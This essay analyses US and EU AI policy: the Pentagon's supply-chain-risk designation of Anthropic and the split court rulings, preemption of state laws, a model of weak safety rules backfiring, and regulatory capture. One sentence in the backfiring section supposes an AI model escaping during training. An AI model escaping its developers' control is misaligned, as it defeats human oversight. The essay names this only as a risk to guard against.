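According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the military used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

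That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Amodei negotiated by email with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and Anthropic believed that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

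At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label traditionally used for foreign adversaries, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and made the designation formal on 3 March.

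#### Two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, its judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

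The final rulings also conflict, partly because the statutes define supply chain risk differently. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
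| Anthropic's limits | Outside the definition | Within it, because training Claude not to do certain tasks "manipulates" the product, even without a bad motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished criticism | No violation |
| Result | Set aside the designation under this statute | Upheld the designation under this statute, by two votes to one |

In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The California judgment remained in effect after the Washington ruling. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin found no legal basis for the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

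On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

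#### How well the case fits

The Pentagon had a serious argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank allied with Trump, argues that an armed force cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses, and that elected officials, not a company, should decide how a country defends itself. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, but claimed the right to decline uses it thought its product was unfit for. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

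However, the Pentagon had pursued its military aims under the same two limits since 2024 and objected only after adopting a new policy on contracts, so those aims alone do not explain the break. Lin concluded that the government mainly wanted to make an example of a critic. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a risk, and his department kept negotiating afterwards. The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim, so the motive is still in dispute.

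The June suspension of Fable and Mythos fits the claim even less well, because the government was stricter than Anthropic in that case. Officials concerned about national security can evidently demand fewer limits on their own use of a model while demanding more limits on everyone else's.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could also affect ordinary safety work. Frontier developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which changes what the product will do in much the same way. To ban a supplier, the Pentagon must still find that a risk is significant and that no milder measure would suffice, so an ordinary refusal should not lead to a ban. But a developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to offer a version that refuses less.

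### Political change

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, how they protected the resulting weights, and how the model performed in red-teaming. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports regular. President Trump revoked the order, and with it the reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

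The companies mostly continued their own practices. Anthropic and OpenAI kept testing their models with the government institute under voluntary agreements. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks within about a month of the revocation, and xAI published a draft. They had promised at Seoul to do this by February 2025, so their timing owed more to that deadline than to the revocation. That May, Anthropic still said its policy helped satisfy the 2023 White House commitments. It also promised to notify the government if a model needed more than its basic protections, a smaller and voluntary version of the duty that Trump had ended. Version 3.0 of the policy, published nine months later, does not include this promise in its governance commitments.

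State laws in California and New York also use the computing threshold from Biden's order. The president could not revoke these laws along with the order because the states had their own legal authority.

These events support the claim that executive rules are fragile, but they are weaker evidence about why company practices lasted, because several other governments still wanted those practices. The EU's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025, and California was working on a new bill. If every government had lost interest at once, the frameworks might have disappeared too.

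A few practices did slip in the months after the revocation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger. Neither company cited the change of government, and competition explains the late safety document at least as well.

### Disagreement between governments

A company cannot adopt the government's position if governments disagree. In the United States, the main dispute is over whether federal law should override, or preempt, state laws. Companies that operate nationwide complain that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and contradictory. Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has passed no comprehensive law to replace them, so preemption would leave a gap.

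In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House that March to relieve developers of state rules, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also wanted a national standard. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the provision, as did Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who argued in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban was too blunt. The Senate voted almost unanimously in July to remove it from the bill.

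Supporters failed again that December, when they tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to make some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI laws, and to draft a federal law overriding state laws that conflicted with his policy. The order could not repeal any state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

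The November 2026 elections made broad preemption less likely. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can still veto a federal law that leaves the states free to regulate, so state laws will most likely stand in the short term. In that case, the new laws in New York and Illinois will take effect on schedule. The Democratic majority may still accept some preemption in exchange for strong federal rules, since many of its members want a national law.

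Companies' behaviour mostly fits the claim. OpenAI wanted relief from state rules but still wrote a compliance framework for California and the EU. Meta's behaviour fits less well because it refused to sign the EU Code, though it must still obey the law behind the Code.

Preemption also divides both companies and governments among themselves. In 2025 Anthropic was on the same side as Republican governors, while OpenAI was closer to a Republican White House. A company can therefore find a government that agrees with it on most questions, so converging with one government sometimes means diverging from another.

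### Willingness to bind

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for binding rules, while the White House preferred self-policing and collected signatures on the voluntary Accord. The theory of forestalling predicts the reverse, because a company that acts only to prevent a law should not ask for one.

The theory can partly explain the request. State laws were spreading, and a company might ask for one federal law to forestall several stricter state ones. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because Amodei would let states go further than a federal law in most areas.

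Anthropic's earlier policies suggest a different motive, which is that regulation would make its rivals cautious too. The footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them also committed it to press the US government for regulation if that happened. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the best way to apply its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. It took both positions well before the November elections. Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than this reasoning implied. Its draft bill and Amodei's five principles came later and answer some of that criticism. The suspension of its models in June also gave it a reason to prefer a statute to private letters.

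A company also risks little by asking for a law that the president is likely to veto, because it gets credit for responsibility and may never have to comply. The new Congress will provide a better test, because a bill with a real chance of passing will impose specific burdens. The theory that companies act only to forestall law will be very hard to defend if OpenAI and Anthropic support such a bill even when it includes audits or delays that would hurt them. It will be much more plausible if they support regulation in general but oppose each bill. For now, forestalling law remains a plausible motive for signing the Accord, but not the only motive for everything companies do.

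In 2026 the White House threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, barred it from federal work and suspended its best models, but it resisted a law that would have set out in advance what companies must do and what officials may do to them. This fits the claim that the government wanted to keep its discretion, but the claim fails outside Washington. The EU and California wanted binding rules and some of the same companies resisted them, so a company's willingness to be bound depends heavily on what the rule contains.

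### When a weak rule lowers safety

Even a binding rule that both sides accept can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model with two kinds of company. A generalist trains a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as health care.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, with strict penalties for falling short. The generalist then decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add. Either company can also choose not to participate. Finally, they sell the product and divide the revenue in a fixed proportion. The specialist's minimum applies to the finished product, so the safety the generalist has already provided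 counts toward it.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies share equally, and adding safety costs a company the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level is then 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875 on safety (its 0.25 share of the revenue minus a cost of 0.0625).

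Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it would have reached anyway. If the generalist adds nothing, the specialist will have to supply the whole 0.4. The generalist then receives 0.2 in revenue and pays nothing, which is better than the 0.1875 it would net by investing as before. It stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

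| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist's profit on safety | Specialist's profit on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Finished product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Finished product must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | –0.06 |
| Generalist must reach 0.3 and finished product 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

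In the third row, the specialist loses money on safety but stays in business because it also earns money from the product's performance. A minimum below 0.375 would have no effect in this example, since the generalist would earn more by investing as before. The harmful minimums are therefore between 0.375 and 0.5.

In the last row, where the rule binds both companies at a suitable level, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without a rule. Each would have liked to invest more if it were sure the other would too, and the rule gives them that assurance. This is another reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation.

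Laufer and colleagues prove that some rule of this kind will backfire in a broad class of cases, provided that the companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. A rule can backfire only if it sets a minimum no higher than the level the market would have reached by itself and falls wholly or mainly on the specialist. The generalist must also know the rule in advance and expect the specialist to comply.

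The economic model also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. This is reasonable for some risks, such as bad medical advice, which a hospital's software supplier can check for and block. But the supplier can't do anything about an AI model that escapes during training or a thief who copies the weights from the developer. Laufer and colleagues also note that adapting an AI model can damage its existing safeguards, which their economic model leaves out. They prove their result for simplified companies and do not test it on real ones.

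SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to the generalist, meaning the developer, so the theoretical model gives no reason to expect them to backfire in this way. The danger would be greater if Congress overrode state laws on developers and left only weak rules for the businesses that use their AI models. A developer could then cut its own spending on safety and leave hospitals and banks to meet the minimum safety standard.

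## Regulatory capture and whose interests the agreement serves

Some critics suspect that companies and governments agree on AI rules mainly because the rules suit the companies. These critics disagree about how the companies benefit. Some expect the rules to ruin start-ups, while others think the rules require almost nothing. A law would also suit AI developers if it left the hospitals and banks that use their models to pay for safety.

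### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Each company may gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. He also found that, in the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more closely with railways.

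Later definitions of capture vary in strictness. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one that covers any process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Under that definition, a company's correction of a technical mistake in a bill would count as capture. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), require evidence that rules have repeatedly moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended and caused this. Their definition is more useful for AI because companies have had some part in nearly every AI rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture does not require bribery or bad faith.

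Capture could take three forms in AI, and each calls for different evidence.

| Form | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that shut out rivals | Fewer new developers after a rule takes effect, and established companies that pushed for its costly parts | Any effective safeguard would have cost as much |
| Rules weakened to suit companies | A strict clause that disappears after companies object, with no better reason on record | The clause was unworkable |
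| Officials who depend on companies for knowledge | Officials who adopt a company's tests without being able to check them, or who favour companies that may later hire them | The company's method is the best available |

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know more about it than their regulators do.

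### The argument that regulation protects large companies

Trump's adviser David Sacks has made this argument most persistently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He repeated the charge when Amodei published his five principles for federal law, objecting to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" in remarks reproduced by Ya Libnan.

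Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the cost of complying with AI rules is fixed, so it doesn't depend on a company's size.
2. A fixed cost is a heavier burden on a small company than on a large one.
3. The leading companies helped write the rules.
4. The rules therefore protect the leading companies from smaller rivals.

Much of the cost of complying is fixed. A developer has to write a safety framework, set up a system for reporting incidents and pay lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Testing costs depend more on how many models a company makes. A large developer can spread the cost of testing one model over all its customers, but a company that builds a separate small model for each of 200 clients might have to pay for 200 tests.

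The second premise is arithmetic. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it takes 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million, and 0.01% of Birch's $20 billion. The EU's privacy law, which covers companies of almost every size, also provides evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which made the market about 17% more concentrated. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

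However, American laws on frontier models exempt small developers from most duties, and Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic cites such exemptions in its defence. SB 53 fully covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so the same $2 million would be at most about 0.4% of a covered company's revenue, which a company with the money to train a frontier model can afford.

Companies may stop growing to keep an exemption. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of French companies with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules began to apply. This risk seems small under SB 53, because a developer with $499 million in revenue would be unlikely to turn down sales to save $2 million. The EU has no revenue threshold for its duties on the most capable models, although the Code allows simpler procedures for smaller companies. Sacks's argument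 is therefore stronger in Europe than in California.

#### Small custom models

Sacks's other complaint, about the small custom models that businesses use, deserves more attention because the businesses that adapt models are often large. SB 53's revenue threshold counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue from banking or cars. The law also adds the computing power used for later modifications to that of the original training run. On one reading, a bank that adapted a very large open model would count as having trained a frontier model, and the revenue exemption would not cover it.

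Legislators could fix this without giving up the rules for developers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which very few banks would do. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 avoids the problem by counting only revenue from AI or spending on AI research.

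Sacks made a related complaint in October about a bill Anthropic had drafted. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected that the bill treated any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier model and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed computing threshold covers more companies over time. If a training run of that size costs $20 million today and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, it will cost about $3.4 million in five years. But a start-up that crossed the threshold could still be exempt if the bill also kept the revenue and spending tests from Anthropic's June framework.

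#### Who wrote the rules, and who would lose

The third premise fits some rules much better than others. Anthropic wrote the draft bill, and developers attended private workshops with the people who wrote the EU Code. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, although legislators took much of its content from company practice.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow if small rivals are exempt. Current American rules most burden other large developers with weaker safety practices, such as Meta and xAI. These companies can easily afford the paperwork, but a compulsory outside test or a waiting period could make them fall behind competitors. Such a rule would help Anthropic commercially and might also make the public safer, so the benefit to Anthropic does not prove capture. The most important evidence for Sacks's argument would be that fewer companies have started training frontier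 models because of SB 53 or the Code, but nobody has shown this.

Sacks also argues that the leading companies don't need a law to slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", since their two companies led the field. If they demanded regulation as a condition of slowing down, he wrote, people would see it as blackmail. His challenge is a useful test of sincerity, and Anthropic has partly met it by delaying the training of its next model without a law. But the challenge doesn't address the companies' worry that rivals would catch up during a longer delay.

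#### Liability as the alternative

Sacks would rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) defends this approach because liability grows with what a product does, whereas an audit costs a start-up and a giant about the same. The EU is adopting stricter liability rules as well as safety rules. The new liability rules start on 9 December, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

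Liability is a weaker deterrent for small companies that could cause large disasters. If a start-up with $50 million in assets releases a model that helps someone cause $1 billion in damage, a court can take the $50 million, but the victims bear the other $950 million. The start-up therefore has less reason to prevent the disaster than a company that could pay in full.

Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay never mentioned product liability. In his November essay, Amodei argues that regulation should add to existing liability, and that compliance with the regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits (passage reproduced in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking a law mainly to shield itself would be unlikely to give up that protection.

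### The charge that the rules ask too little

Other critics think the companies want weak rules. Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that he wants the government to make the whole industry do what Anthropic already does. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

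Sacks's charge and Karpf's can both be true of the same rule. If a law requires something that Anthropic already does and xAI does not, xAI has to make costly changes to comply while Anthropic has to make none. But a rule that requires nothing new of any developer cannot shut out competitors.

These critics found their best evidence in Anthropic's draft bill, the confidential text of which *Politico* published on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence and would let developers pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Critics also thought a dangerous model would be harder to stop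 under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the passages on state law. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to turn into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes his reply and objects that an opening offer sets the terms for later bargaining. Amodei's November principles are much stronger than the draft. For example, he wants a longer wait before a new model helps build its successors than Anthropic plans to try itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The charge that Anthropic asks only for what it already does therefore fits the October draft better than the November essay, though the bill it eventually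 supports in Congress will matter more than either.

#### Which duties went further than company practice

Karpf's charge is easier to test against existing rules, by comparing each duty with what the leading developers were doing when legislators or drafters adopted it.

| Duty | Earlier company practice | Did the rule go further? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (SB 53) | Most leading developers had one | Barely |
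| Follow the framework or risk a fine (SB 53) | Companies could abandon theirs | Yes |
| Report serious incidents by a deadline (SB 53, RAISE, the EU Code) | The main policies set no deadline for telling officials | Yes |
| Publish a summary of training content (AI Act) | Rare among the largest developers | Yes |
| Commission outside evaluation of the riskiest models (EU Code) | Common but optional | Yes, with exceptions |
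| Undergo a yearly independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Anthropic had promised an outside review of its procedures; most rivals had not | Yes, for most |
| Set conditions for halting development | Eight of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had some | No American law requires it |

The charge is too broad, since several duties went beyond what companies were already doing. The laws added most on reporting and enforcement and least on when a company must stop, the decision that could cost a developer the most money. Legislators also dropped the duties in SB 1047 that would have let a court judge whether a safety plan was good enough. This pattern fits the second form of capture fairly well, but it also fits a legislature that did not know where to set the limit.

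### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems officials think about. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academics and nine named the management of information. The study shows what informed people believe about company influence, but not how often that influence changes a law.

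In 2023 *Time* obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. The final Act does not automatically classify them as high-risk, but it imposes separate duties on providers of such models.

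In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to California state senator Wiener, asking him to amend SB 1047 by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to penalise a company before any harm occurred. In August legislators removed the agency and narrowed that power. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The timing and the match between request and result are good evidence of influence, but they don't prove capture, because Anthropic gave reasons that a disinterested person could accept, such as the risk of writing detailed rules for an immature science.

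Access to officials is easier to document than its effects. Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors*, citing Reuters, reports that the White House discussed its draft testing framework with staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the framework was expected to exempt American open-weight models. This exemption would suit Meta and Nvidia, which both release such models. But the administration had encouraged open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so it may not have needed persuading.

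#### Dependence on company knowledge

Officials may come to depend on companies even without lobbying. In Hassabis's plan for an industry standards body, the first tests "would be developed in consultation with Frontier Labs". Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* objects that companies would help design the tests they were about to take, and that the plan set no date for independent tests. The lack of a date is a more serious problem than the companies' involvement, since developers may well know best how to test their models.

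Pay creates another form of dependence. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects an embedded evaluator who earns a fifth as much to apply for one eventually, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's failed audits of Enron. Research on patents supports part of his worry. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. The prospect of a job was enough to influence the examiners, even without a deal.

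### Lobbying and election spending

Federal lobbying reports show how much a company spent and which subjects it discussed, but not what it asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million, though that covered every issue it lobbied on.

Companies and their executives have spent larger sums on elections, and on opposite sides. Leading the Future favours a single national framework over separate state laws. It is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In January 2026 the group announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safety rules and opposes overriding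 state laws unless a strong federal law replaces them. *The New York Times* reported the same month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. These figures date from early in the campaign and do not show what each side had spent by November.

The two camps took opposite sides when Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. *TechCrunch* reported in February that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on advertisements against him, while a group connected to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him.

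The companies also disagree in public. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) contrasts Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, with Amodei and others who fear the spread of dangerous capabilities. Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to all developers, and Meta releases open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

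AI companies disagree about policy, so they cannot capture it as a single interest, although one group of them still could. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington and found little connection between the money on each side and the result. Wealthy groups often had wealthy opponents, and on most issues policy did not change. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so companies that want no regulation can benefit from a stalemate without persuading anyone.

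### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Limits on industry seats

Governments can limit how many industry members sit on an advisory body, or exclude people with a financial interest. Evidence from the US Food and Drug Administration suggests these limits need careful design. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of the agency's drug advisory committees. Excluding members with declared conflicts of interest would have made some votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any result. Pham-Kanter (2014) found that members with financial ties only to the company under review were more likely to vote for its product, while members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

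For AI, this suggests excluding people from decisions about their own employer or client before limiting industry expertise in general. The rule would help less when a committee writes standards for every large developer, because its industry members may share an interest in keeping those standards weak.

#### Open drafting

Publishing drafts and inviting comments lets outsiders object before a rule is final. Civil society groups objected to drafts of the EU Code, and the drafters then made companies look for risks to fundamental rights. But an open process tends to favour those who can afford to take part. Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with changes to more than 30 American federal rules. Agencies altered the rules to suit businesses but not other commenters, and business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. Open drafting would probably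 work better if governments funded some of the groups that cannot afford to take part and published who had proposed each change.

#### A voice for businesses that use AI

Businesses that buy AI models, including JPMorgan, General Motors and Pfizer, have begun to ask for more influence over AI policy (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* reports that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, has approached more than 40 companies in banking, energy, water, transport and other industries. His group would share information about AI risks and work with the government on safeguards.

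These companies have the money and expertise to challenge developers' claims. They also have a strong reason to oppose the kind of law Laufer and colleagues warn about, which leaves customers to pay for safety the developer could have provided. But they would be just as willing to shift costs onto their own customers or workers, so they cannot represent the public. There is no evidence yet that their involvement has improved an AI rule.

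#### Publicly funded expertise

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funded from outside the industry. Some evidence from state legislatures suggests that this would help. Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group in which companies and conservative legislators draft laws together. Legislators were more likely to copy its bills in states where they had fewer staff and less time for policy work. Those states may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the theory that officials borrow from companies when they cannot do the work themselves.

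Expertise within government would address all three forms of capture. An agency with its own testers can tell whether a company's objection to a strict clause is genuine, and whether a costly requirement makes anyone safer. It would still have to compete with the salaries that developers pay. But the American testing centre is thought to need $84 million a year, which is less than Leading the Future raised in 2025.
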